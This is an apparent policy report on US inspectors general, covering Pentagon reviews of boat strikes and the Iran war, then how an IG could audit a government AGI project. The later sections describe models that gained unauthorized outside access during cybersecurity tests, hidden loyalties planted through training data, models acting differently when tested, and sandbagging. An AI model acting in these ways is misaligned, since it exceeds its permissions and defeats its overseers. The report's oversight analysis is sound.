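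The freeze did not last. On May 11, 2026, Moring's office announced an evaluation of whether the regional command had followed approved targeting methods. By then the strikes had hit nearly 60 vessels and killed more than 190 people, according to a CNN story carried by KTVZ. The evaluation covers six stages, from the commander's intent to the assessment after a strike. Congress had not requested it. The office told the Washington Examiner that it had started the work on its own initiative (*Pentagon inspector general to review US strikes on suspected drug boats*).

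The evaluation is narrower than the public argument about the strikes. A command could follow every approved step and still carry out an unlawful attack if the order itself was unlawful. But an IG can answer the evaluation's question from records, and the answer could be awkward for the department.

In September 2026 Moring and two other IGs published a report on a much larger operation, the war against Iran that had begun on February 28. The war had cost an estimated $33.4 billion by the end of June, including $22.3 billion for munitions, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). The IGs wrote that this use of munitions had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls". They also described bottlenecks in making solid rocket motors and in finding explosives and skilled workers.

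Hegseth had denied there was a shortfall, and President Trump called the claim "mostly fake news". Goldsmith lists other disclosures that did not suit the administration, including that Iran had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings at US bases in eight countries. The IGs also counted four service members killed in July as war deaths, although the Pentagon had put them in a separate category.

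### The law behind the Iran report

Section 419 of title 5 of the US Code required Moring to report on the war. Congress passed the original version in 2013 and expanded it in 2019. The section applies to overseas contingency operations, a legal category that includes many military campaigns abroad, and normally takes effect once an operation has lasted more than 60 days. The chair of CIGIE then has 30 days to choose a lead IG from the inspectors general of the Defense Department, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development.

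The lead IG must plan joint oversight of the whole operation, check the accuracy of what agencies say about its costs and major contracts, and send Congress a quarterly report that is also posted on a public website. These duties end after the first fiscal year in which Congress provides less than $100 million for the operation.

The law applies without the agency head's consent, and the IG can't decline because the subject is too political. But the process is slow. The Iran war passed 60 days at the end of April, and the first report came out in mid-September, six and a half months after the fighting began.

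The law is also vague about content. It requires "a report on the contingency operation" but does not list the questions the report must answer. The first mandatory report on the boat strikes, DoD OIG's *Operation Southern Spear (OSS)* (2026), covered January to March and put the operation's cost to that point at about $647 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *US military's Operation Southern Spear has cost more than $640 million* (2026). The second counted 19 vessels struck and about 56 people killed or presumed dead from April to June, as Seapower's *Officials provide progress update on Operation Southern Spear* (2026) reported. These figures are useful, but only a separate evaluation can show whether the military chose its targets properly.

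Moring is also the lead IG for a classified operation, according to a DoD OIG report to Congress, so the public cannot judge his work on it.

### Does a mandate matter more than the inspector?

Goldsmith asked why an IG whom Trump had nominated and Hegseth had endorsed published facts that contradicted both men. His short answer was "Congress required it." He had similarly argued, about the Signal report, that an IG, even an acting one, is especially powerful with clear support from both parties in Congress.

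The Defense cases fit this well. Moring hesitated over an evaluation that nobody had required but published a report that the law required. Stebbins, whose position was less secure, finished an inquiry into his own Secretary after a bipartisan request. Senate confirmation or distance from the administration would not easily explain why Moring acted so differently in his two cases.

But Goldsmith wrote about the boat strikes before Moring opened the evaluation. Moring did so without a mandate, and his earlier hesitation now looks like a delay. Two other cases in Goldsmith's essay complicate the argument.

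| Inspector general | Subject | Request or mandate from Congress | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stebbins, acting, Defense | Hegseth's use of Signal | Request from both parties' committee leaders | Critical report after eight months |
| Moring, confirmed, Defense | Targeting of suspected drug boats | None | Reported freeze, then an evaluation from May 2026 |
| Moring, confirmed, Defense | Iran war | Required by section 419 | Report contradicting the President and Secretary |
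| Joseph Cuffari, confirmed, Homeland Security | Secretary Kristi Noem's $220 million advertising campaign | None that Goldsmith mentions | Complaint to Congress of obstruction; Trump later fired Noem |
| Anthony D'Esposito, confirmed, Labor | Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer's conduct | None that Goldsmith mentions | Resignations of her chief of staff and his deputy |

Cuffari and D'Esposito were both Trump appointees, and each pursued a member of his Cabinet, so a mandate is evidently not necessary. Goldsmith suggests that Cuffari succeeded because the White House wanted Noem out anyway. He found D'Esposito's case more puzzling, because Chavez-DeRemer still seemed to have Trump's support at the time.

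One possible explanation is that these inquiries, like the one into Signal, concerned a secretary's own conduct. A President can disown a secretary much more easily than a war or a campaign of strikes that he ordered, so an IG has more reason to fear him when examining the war or the strikes. In the two cases of that kind, the legally required reports came out, while the optional evaluation started late. Mandates may therefore matter most when the subject is the President's own policy, but two cases are very thin evidence.

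The Iran report has other possible explanations. News organizations had already reported the munitions shortage, so suppressing the report would not have kept it secret. The finding came from the Pentagon office responsible for buying and maintaining weapons, and Moring may have found it easier to repeat the department's own assessment than to make an accusation. Some officials may have welcomed the finding because it helps the case for a larger munitions budget. Moring's staff also had a routine to follow, since IGs have issued quarterly reports of this kind for more than a decade.

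Hegseth knew about the report long before it came out and could have tried to prohibit it. Goldsmith notes that it was debatable whether his power to do so applied, and using it might have drawn more attention to the shortage than the report did.

The mandate does not explain everything in the report either. Moring had to publish something on the war, but section 419 did not require him to count the four July deaths, which fell outside the period he was covering. A more timid IG could have met the deadline with a less thorough report, so the choice of IG still matters a good deal even when Congress requires the work.

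A mandate also protects an inspector general's work better than it protects their job. Michael Atkinson lost his post after handling the Ukraine complaint as the law required. Glenn Fine kept publishing the war reports after Trump wanted them stopped in 2019. Trump replaced him in 2020, but the reports continued.

### Fewer staff and fewer reports

An administration that cannot stop a particular report can still leave an IG with too few staff to do much other work. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) compared the output of IGs in Cabinet departments in the six months to March 2026 with their average from 2020 to 2024. The average office issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. By the end of May 2026, its staff was 19% smaller than in December 2024.

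The three departments with the deepest staff cuts also had the steepest falls in investigative reports.

| Department | Change in IG staff since December 2024 | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development | −25% | −59% |

The cuts probably caused a good part of the decline, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates their effect. A government shutdown closed many offices for 43 days in October and November 2025, almost a quarter of the six months that the Partnership measured. The Partnership discussed the shutdown as a reason IGs' twice-yearly reports came out late, but the lost weeks may also have reduced the number of audits and investigations. The totals don't measure whether the quality of the remaining reports changed, and they leave out the CIA and the ODNI, which are not Cabinet departments.

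Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026) gave a lower estimate of the staff losses, about 12% across all IG offices, according to Government Executive (2026). That estimate appeared in March, before the Partnership's latest data, and covered more offices, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

Congress has resisted some of this by declining to cut IG funding on average since fiscal year 2024, despite the administration's repeated requests. But the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* explains that the administration has more control over staff than over money. Even if Congress keeps funding level, the administration can offer people incentives to leave or not fill vacancies. The analysis also found that the five offices facing the steepest combined cuts had all lost their IGs at the start of the administration. Perhaps an office without a confirmed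 leader is less able to defend its budget, or perhaps the administration already disliked those offices.

When an IG's office loses staff, reporting mandates do more to protect oversight of the programs they cover, but they also take more away from other work. An IG who must publish a quarterly war report will take people from discretionary work, which includes most investigations. This may be why investigations have declined faster than audits. If Congress required many more reports without paying for more auditors, IGs could meet every deadline and have nobody left to follow up an unexpected tip.

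### Who investigates the inspectors?

Leaders who resist an IG often say that the IG is biased or incompetent, and sometimes they are right. CIGIE's Integrity Committee is supposed to settle such complaints, but it has not done this well. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (June 2026) found that between October 2020 and March 2025 the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases, and completed 15 investigations.

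Many complaints to such a committee have nothing to do with the officials it covers, so the small number of cases is not in itself a scandal. But one program manager decided which complaints were frivolous, without the lawyer's check that the committee's own standards required. The chair had dropped that check in January 2021 without recording the decision. The GAO also estimated that in 76% of cases the committee missed at least one requirement for opening and reviewing them, most often a deadline.

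The law calls for the committee to finish investigating an IG within 150 days, but five investigations that the GAO examined took between 427 and 1,246 days. Five cases are too few to represent the rest, but even the fastest took almost three times as long as it should have. With delays this long, a falsely accused IG could spend years unable to clear their name, and a bad IG could stay in office for most of a presidential term. The committee can only recommend action, and whoever appointed the IG decides what to do.

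The GAO also found that the committee's final reports sometimes reached different conclusions from the IG's office that investigated, without explaining why in detail. The GAO made eight recommendations, and CIGIE agreed with them.

In the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report*, the four House Republicans who had requested the GAO's review went further, questioning whether CIGIE could investigate misconduct effectively and asking it for documents that might help them write legislation. Before the August recess, their committee advanced a bill to abolish CIGIE and move many of its main duties to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the Executive Office of the President.

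John Roth, a former IG of the Department of Homeland Security, opposed the bill in POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (2026). He argued that IGs need an organization of their peers to maintain their standards and to speak for them when an agency denies them information. *Letter in opposition to the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act* (2026), from the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), points out that CIGIE also runs a training institute. Under section 419, CIGIE's chair chooses the lead IG for each war, so someone else would have to make that choice.

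The GAO's findings justify changing how the Integrity Committee works, and perhaps adding to its full-time staff of only three, but not giving its work to the White House. If OMB handled complaints against IGs, people who work for the President could investigate an IG who had embarrassed him. The administration already has some power over the council. White House budget officials withheld CIGIE's funds in 2025, even though most of its money comes from contributions by the IGs' own offices.

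## What would auditing a government AGI project require?

The US government has not announced a project to build AGI, though people with some influence have proposed one. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Three months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). Chessen and Martell instead argued for an open, civilian-led program like Apollo in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Ackerman went further, calling for the AI companies to be nationalized in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026). An open program would be much easier to audit, because outsiders could read its reports and challenge them.

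One existing program, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, has some of the same features. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into an AI platform. The program's stated purpose is scientific discovery, not AGI.

The government has mostly left building advanced AI to companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". But the government already uses these companies' models for sensitive work. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites reports that the military used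 Anthropic's model Claude in a raid in Venezuela and to help with targeting in the war against Iran. An IG may therefore have to audit secret uses of advanced AI well before any government AGI project exists.

### What the published designs say about oversight

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most detailed public design, and it gives IGs a role. It proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or forbid the training of large new models and some internal uses of them. An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

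She thought the DoD IG could cover a project structured as a defense contract. She also noted that IGs may investigate a "substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety", which could include a catastrophic risk from AI. But she doubted that existing IG offices or the GAO had the technical expertise, and suggested a special IG for the project. She seems right about expertise, but for a secret project, the Secretary of Defense's power to direct or stop the DoD IG's most sensitive work could matter just as much.

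*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists and uses the chain of command for nuclear weapons as a model. It calls for several leaders to sign off on major decisions. It also relays a former intelligence executive's idea of an ombudsman for AI control, who would have technical expertise and some authority over the whole project. Its chapters on AI control and the chain of command do not mention IGs.

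This leaves a gap, because the ombudsman would report to the project's leaders, whereas an IG also reports to Congress. Reporting to the leaders could work if they wanted to hear about problems, but would do little if they were causing them.

Harris and Harris recommended that overseers talk to the project's researchers "directly and constantly". People at AI companies and in government had told them that some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. IGs already have a legal right to question employees, and several can also question contractors' employees, so this part of the design would not need a new kind of official.

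Forethought, a research organization, called for someone to draft a template for a government AI project that no small group could use to seize power. It suggested requiring external audits and expanding the GAO's capacity to audit AI in national security, but it did not mention IGs either.

### Five things to check

An auditor of an AGI project would have at least five jobs, and they call for quite different evidence.

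| What to check | Evidence needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and computing use | Contracts, invoices, chip inventories, electricity records, logs of what each training run used | Managers can hide a training run under a vague label |
| Security of model weights | A list of every copy, access logs, results of attempted break-ins | Finding no sign of theft does not prove that nobody stole them |
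| Safety tests against the decision to proceed | Full test transcripts, drafts of the safety argument, written dissents, dated minutes | A model may behave better when it can tell it is in a test |
| Who instructs the models, and for what | Prompts, outputs, actions the model took, users' identities, the authorization for each task | Nobody may have kept the logs |
| Whether a model serves particular people | Training data, the rules for rewarding the model, a record of every change and who made it | The loyalty may show only in rare circumstances |

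Inspectors general would find spending the most familiar thing to audit. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that a large project would use too much energy to conceal, so detecting it would be easier than determining what it did with its computers. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted technical teams to report whenever "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, rose by a set amount. An auditor who looked only at hours of machine time could miss a large jump in capability from better algorithms.

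An auditor could also use computing records to settle some disputes about safety. OpenAI had promised a substantial share of its computing power to research on controlling advanced AI, and Harris and Harris took the departure of senior technical staff as a sign that it had not kept the promise. In a government project, an auditor with the logs could check a similar promise by adding up the computing hours spent on that research.

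An auditor would need to check that the model's weights are secure, but the project would have good reason to keep people away from them, including auditors, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The auditor could do most of this work without touching the weights, by testing the access controls and reading the logs of who used them. Harris and Harris wrote that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. Much of their evidence is anonymous or redacted, so readers cannot easily judge the claim, but an auditor with a security clearance could.

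An auditor can compare test results with the decision to proceed only if someone wrote that decision down. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed four checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before anyone in the project uses the model, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. She acknowledged that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models far beyond today's, but even an incomplete one would give an auditor claims and evidence to test.

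### How much there is to read

An auditor with full legal access to test records could still have too many to review. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts.

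The search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff discovered them in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

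One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to spend one minute on each of those 9.2 million transcripts. An auditor would therefore have to use AI for much of the reading, and that AI could miss things just as Anthropic's did. The fourth incident, however, suggests that an outsider's request for files can be useful even before the outsider reads them, because it makes the organization look again.

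### Who is the model working for?

AI could make some government decisions easier to audit. As Forethought points out, AI systems automatically record much of what they do, and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behavior. But this works only if someone keeps the records. Government contracts often forbid an AI company from keeping any data from the government's use of its model. This protects secrets from the company, but an IG may have nothing to examine if the agency does not keep its own logs. Forethought wants the law to require comprehensive logs and treat them as federal records.

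Logs would be especially important because users can give an AI model almost any instruction. Harris and Harris contrasted this with nuclear weapons, whose operators mostly choose where to aim and whether to launch. An auditor would need to see the instruction, who gave it, and what authority that person had. An order to analyze phone records might be routine intelligence work or unlawful spying on a political opponent, and an auditor might not be able to tell which from the prompt alone.

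A hidden loyalty would be harder to find. Someone with access to training could teach a model to favor a particular official, or to help that official break the law, while behaving normally for everyone else. Forethought argues that even a model perfectly obedient to its leader would be catastrophic if the leader was staging a coup. A former Israeli cyber operative warned Harris and Harris that China or Russia might tamper with an American model's training data to plant a secret way to control it.

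Questioning the model would probably not be enough, since it might show a hidden loyalty only in response to a certain person or phrase. The auditor would do better to check who chose the training data, who could change it, and whether the model in use is the one the testers approved. These checks would help against both a disloyal official and a foreign spy. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, so at least one developer already treats this risk as something to assess.

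If the model served the agency head, the usual reporting route would be a serious problem, because most IGs report flagrant abuses to Congress through the agency head. The CIA IG and the IC IG could do better, since they must tell the intelligence committees directly about inquiries into certain senior officials.

### Where the project sits

An auditor's legal position would depend heavily on which department ran the project.

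| Host | Likely auditor | What helps the auditor | What hurts the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | DoD IG | Can compel contractors' staff and former officials to testify | The Secretary can direct the most sensitive work, or stop it |
| NSA | NSA IG, possibly with the DoD IG or IC IG | The NSA's own director cannot stop the audit | The Secretary of Defense can, and the President can block a GAO lawsuit for records |
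| CIA | CIA IG | Must tell the committees directly about a serious refusal of documents | The Director can stop the audit |
| Energy Department laboratory | Energy IG | The Secretary can withhold certain secrets but cannot prohibit the audit | Staff might not be able to use the urgent concern procedure |
| Company under contract | The IG of the agency that pays | Can subpoena the company's documents | The company may dispute what the contract covers |

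On paper, an auditor's position looks strongest if the project is at an Energy Department laboratory and weakest if it is an ordinary Defense Department program, mainly because the Secretary of Defense has more power to interfere. But a President choosing where to put the project would probably care more about some other factor.

A company working under contract is perhaps the most likely arrangement, at least at first. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts without nationalizing them, although lawyers dispute how far the Act goes. The IG's jurisdiction would then depend on the contract, so a company could argue that research it had funded itself was outside the audit, even if the government's model relied on that research.

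A project might also combine several of these hosts. Suppose a company trained a model on an Energy laboratory's computers and the NSA then used it. The Energy IG could examine the training, but the instructions the NSA gave the model would be in the NSA's logs. An IG looking for a hidden loyalty would need to examine both the training and the logs. The two IGs could agree to work together, but neither could order the other to cooperate.

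### Do inspectors general have the skill?

IGs have audited military AI before, though those audits largely covered management and computer security. In June 2020 the DoD IG reported that the Pentagon's central AI office still needed a reliable way to account for the department's AI projects. The IG also found that four military components and two contractors had not consistently protected their AI data. Some had not enforced strong passwords or checked their networks for unusual activity.

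A competent auditor can find failings like these without knowing much about AI, and they would matter a lot in a project whose model weights were worth stealing. The same auditor would have more trouble telling whether a model had deliberately done badly on a test to hide its abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that people who understand both auditing and AI are rare, and IGs cannot match what AI companies pay.

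A review by METR gives some idea of what a skilled outsider can find out, and what it takes. In October 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. They called their review "relatively lightweight".

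Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about the risk but trusted the monitoring too much.

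METR then looked much more closely at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

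Here too, the private material was less reassuring than the public report. Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models available in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

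Anthropic's public statement was not false, and its private estimate was uncertain. But someone who read only the public statement could reasonably disagree with someone who read the private estimate about whether a warning threshold had been crossed. In a government project, Congress might see only the equivalent of the public statement, so the IG would need the private estimate and the data behind it.

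This work was small compared with auditing a whole project. METR spent about half a person-year on roughly one question about one company, and its staff already understood the subject. To cover all five jobs, an IG would need a considerably larger team of specialists, working with ordinary auditors and investigators.

### Access by permission and access by law

An IG would have a large advantage over METR, which works at Anthropic by agreement. For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic also announced in October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and it gave up its veto over publishing their risk analysis.

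Anthropic could still redact METR's assessment of its research speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep out information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is sensible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check much of METR's reasoning. METR could at least say that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it.

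Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR had too few staff, was too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic could not take back. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

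He wrote his criticism before Anthropic expanded METR's access, and METR's later findings were unflattering to the company. He is still right that an invitation is a weaker basis for oversight than a law. A law gives an IG a right to records, and the company cannot withdraw that right, though an agency head may be able to stop the audit.

Social ties would also be a problem for government auditors. The people best able to audit an AGI project have mostly worked at AI companies or alongside their staff, and some will own shares in those companies. An IG who hired them freely might have them checking their friends' work, but one who refused to hire anyone with such ties might have hardly any experts.

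### Can an audit keep up?

The legal deadlines look slow compared with the pace of AI research. If the Secretary of Defense stopped an audit, up to 60 days could pass before Congress received the Secretary's reasons. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, 60 days would yield about as much progress as 114 days did before, or between 90 and 168 days at the ends of the interval.

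These figures are rough. METR got between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate using other reasonable analyses, and 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. A government project might also move more slowly because of its security rules, but two months would still matter unless the project were much slower.

Ordinary audits are a bigger problem than the notice deadline because they take longer and happen more often. The DoD IG's review of Secretary Hegseth's use of Signal took eight months, though it concerned only a few messages sent by one man. At METR's central estimate, Anthropic would make as much progress in those eight months as it previously made in about 15. METR worked faster than the IG, but it still published its view of the mid-July models on November 5, nearly four months later.

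An IG could not stop a dangerous training run in time. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted junior technical staff to be able to halt one immediately, and imagined them sending a written justification to the project's compliance and risk teams within the hour. No IG's office works like that, and one that tried would probably do its other work worse.

An IG could more usefully check whether those emergency arrangements work. The office could ask how often staff had halted a run, who had restarted it, and whether anyone had suffered for speaking up. The answers would still be useful months later. But the auditor would need to see the evidence before any irreversible decision, such as giving a model control of important systems.

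### When a developer equips its overseers

OpenAI has offered to help with both skill and speed. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 18, 2026), the company promised democratic governments' oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also plans to test tools that would help reviewers examine the instructions, outputs and actions behind a decision made with AI. OpenAI did not name IGs, but they are obvious candidates for this help.

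The offer addresses a real need. OpenAI argued that small teams using "paper-era methods" cannot review systems that work at machine speed, and the transcripts at Anthropic support this. But the sum is less than 1% of the DoD IG's budget for fiscal year 2024, and OpenAI intends it for many institutions.

If OpenAI's models were part of an AGI project, an IG might use OpenAI's tools, and staff trained by OpenAI, to decide whether OpenAI's work was safe, which would be a conflict of interest. This could cause problems even if everyone acted in good faith. The company's engineers would design the tools around the failures they already knew about, and an auditor trained by them might not look for others. An office that came to rely on free credits could also find it expensive to switch providers.

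OpenAI anticipated some of this. It said that the oversight bodies, not the company, would control the evidence and findings, and that the tools would work with other companies' models "where feasible". These are good terms because they protect the auditor's files from OpenAI, but the auditor could still miss something that the tools fail to detect.

IGs routinely rely on other organizations for expertise, and an auditor who refused all help from AI companies might understand the project much less well. Relying on that help would be most dangerous if a single developer supplied both the model and the only practical way to inspect it. As a check, an IG could run another company's model over the same records and have people read a sample. Federal law also restricts the free services that agencies may accept, so some IGs might have to pay for the help.

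## What arrangement would give an AGI project's auditor the best chance of lasting?

If Congress did nothing, the IG of whichever department ran a government AGI project would become its auditor. Congress could instead create a special IG for that project alone, require several IGs to report on it jointly, or pair an IG with an auditor outside the executive branch, most likely the GAO. No published study seems to compare these four arrangements, so any ranking has to be inferred from the wording of existing laws and the history of similar offices.

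### The special inspector general for Afghanistan

Hastings-Woodhouse suggested a special IG for an AGI project, citing the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) as one precedent. Congress created SIGAR in January 2008 to oversee American spending on rebuilding Afghanistan.

SIGAR had a protection that IGs in defense and intelligence agencies lack. Its founding law, in the amended text that SIGAR published, barred officers of the Defense Department, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) from stopping its audits, investigations or subpoenas, with no exception for national security. SIGIR's *Selected Laws Relating to the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction* contains the same rule for an earlier office in Iraq. Congress has therefore twice created a war-zone auditor whose work these agencies could not block, although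 reconstruction contracts were much less secret than an AGI project would be.

SIGAR could examine work that involved several departments, such as American efforts to build Afghanistan's judiciary, in which State, USAID, Defense and Justice all took part. That reach would also suit an AGI project that trained its models at an Energy Department laboratory and used them at the NSA.

According to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), its investigations led to 171 criminal convictions, and its work as a whole produced about $4.6 billion in actual and potential savings. Agencies carried out 73% of its nearly 1,500 recommendations. After SIGAR pointed out in 2014 that the Afghan air force was underusing its two C-130 cargo planes, the Defense Department bought one more instead of two, which saved $40 million.

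Some of its larger warnings had less effect. Over 11 years, SIGAR repeatedly criticized how the Defense Department paid Afghan forces, including soldiers who did not exist, but the department kept disregarding its advice. The overpayments came to more than $500 million. Defense One's *The $148 billion failure* (2025) describes SIGAR's warnings as largely unheeded. SIGAR's position outside every department may have contributed. In 2020 it found that the Defense Department had a senior official responsible for following up on recommendations from the DoD IG and the GAO, but none for SIGAR's.

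The law stopped officials from cancelling an audit but could not make them cooperate. SIGAR (2022) told Congress in June that the State Department and USAID were withholding information for several audits, including one on whether American money was reaching the Taliban. The agencies' lawyers argued that humanitarian and development aid lay outside SIGAR's jurisdiction, although it had reported on such aid since 2008. A State Department official said staff had orders not to talk to SIGAR without clearance from the department's lawyers. This happened under President Biden, who publicly supported IGs and had declared in April that "the watchdogs are back".

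The military also limited what SIGAR could publish. In January 2015 it classified data that had been public for six years, including how much the United States had spent on Afghan police salaries, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It declassified most of the data within days of SIGAR's next report (Inside Defense, *Afghanistan watchdog warns of increased classification of information*). More restrictions followed in 2017, when commanders told SIGAR that the Afghan government had classified its forces' casualty figures (SIGAR 2017).

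SIGAR's founding law required the office to close 180 days after unspent reconstruction money fell below $250 million. Congress later set a date, and the office shut on January 31, 2026. Its website went offline, and the Modern War Institute at West Point posted a copy of the final report to preserve it. A closing rule based on money would suit an AGI project badly, though it makes sense for construction, because a model could stay in use for years after the government had paid for its training. Congress would do better to keep the office open until the project had retired its models. It can also extend such an office, as it did for the Iraq reconstruction inspector general in the *Iraq Reconstruction Accountability Act of 2006*.

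### Joint reports and an outside partner

IGs already report jointly on overseas military operations, including the war with Iran, under section 419 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. When their jurisdictions overlap, a lead IG decides which of them has the main responsibility. The section covers only the IGs of Defense, State and USAID, so a version for an AGI project would have to name others, probably including the Energy IG, the NSA's IG and the IC IG.

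Congress can also use the title "special inspector general" without creating a separate office. In 2023 it gave the title to the lead IG for Operation Atlantic Resolve, whose work includes American aid to Ukraine. Congress added some duties, such as briefing a committee within 30 days of a request where practicable, but the holder still had to run an existing IG office. A future AGI bill that created a special IG could likewise just give a few extra duties to the DoD IG, whose most sensitive work the Secretary of Defense can direct.

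No existing office seems to pair an IG with the GAO in quite the way an AGI project would need. In one possible design, the IG would do most of the work inside the project and send the GAO its audit plans, findings and list of refused requests. The GAO would check the quality of the audits and tell Congress if the audits stopped. The GAO might need only a few people with access to the project's secrets.

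### How each arrangement would hold up

In this table, "weak" means the failure would probably end useful oversight, "fair" means some would continue, and "good" means most would. The ratings are inferences and assume Congress would copy each model without improving it.

| Failure | Host department's IG | Special IG | Joint IGs | IG paired with the GAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Weak | Weak | Fair | Good |
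| Immediate leave | Weak | Weak | Fair | Good |
| A compliant successor | Weak | Weak | Fair | Fair |
| A prohibition order | Weak | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Not being read in | Fair | Weak | Fair | Fair |
| Lost staff or money | Fair | Weak | Fair | Good |
| A report nobody acts on | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair |

Being careful cannot by itself protect an IG from removal. After dismissing the DoD IG and others in January 2025, President Trump said "I don't know them", according to Stars and Stripes (2025). A special IG would be no safer, because SIGAR's law allowed removal on the same terms as for other IGs. Trump also dismissed John Sopko, who had led SIGAR since 2012, that January, according to Full Measure's *Sopko (Watch)* (2025). Sopko had already announced that his office was winding down.

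The joint arrangement lost its leaders too, but its reports continued. Within three weeks Trump had fired the IGs of all three agencies in the group, the last being USAID's (Knickmeyer, 2025). The Lead Inspector General for OES (2025) still published the group's January to March report on American operations concerning Afghanistan, signed by acting officials. The U.S. Department of Defense (2026) published another report in the series after SIGAR had finished its final report. The duty to report thus outlasted both the fired IGs and the special office. The arrangement is rated only "fair" because a report can appear on time and still leave out things it should include.

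Putting the IG on leave would have similar effects. The 2022 rules let a President do this without delay after finding that the IG is a threat, and such a finding would be easy to write about someone who knew an AGI project's secrets. An IG on leave cannot enter the building, but the GAO or the other IGs could continue the work with what they already had.

Under SIGAR's law, the President appoints the special IG without the Senate's consent, which makes a compliant successor particularly easy to install. Congress probably wanted speed, since it gave the President 30 days to fill the post. Requiring Senate consent would help somewhat, although the Senate has confirmed IGs with close ties to the officials they oversee. To control a joint group, a President would have to find several compliant people, but Trump's nominees already hold the posts at Defense, the CIA and the ODNI. In the paired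 arrangement, a compliant IG could stop sharing work with the GAO. The GAO would notice and could tell Congress, though it might then learn little about the project itself.

A special IG would be the hardest to stop with a prohibition order, as long as Congress copies SIGAR's protection and names every agency involved. In a joint group of IGs, each agency head could still prohibit their own IG's work, but one order would not necessarily stop the others. The GAO could continue its audit if the project were at an Energy Department laboratory, but it would have much more trouble getting records at an intelligence agency.

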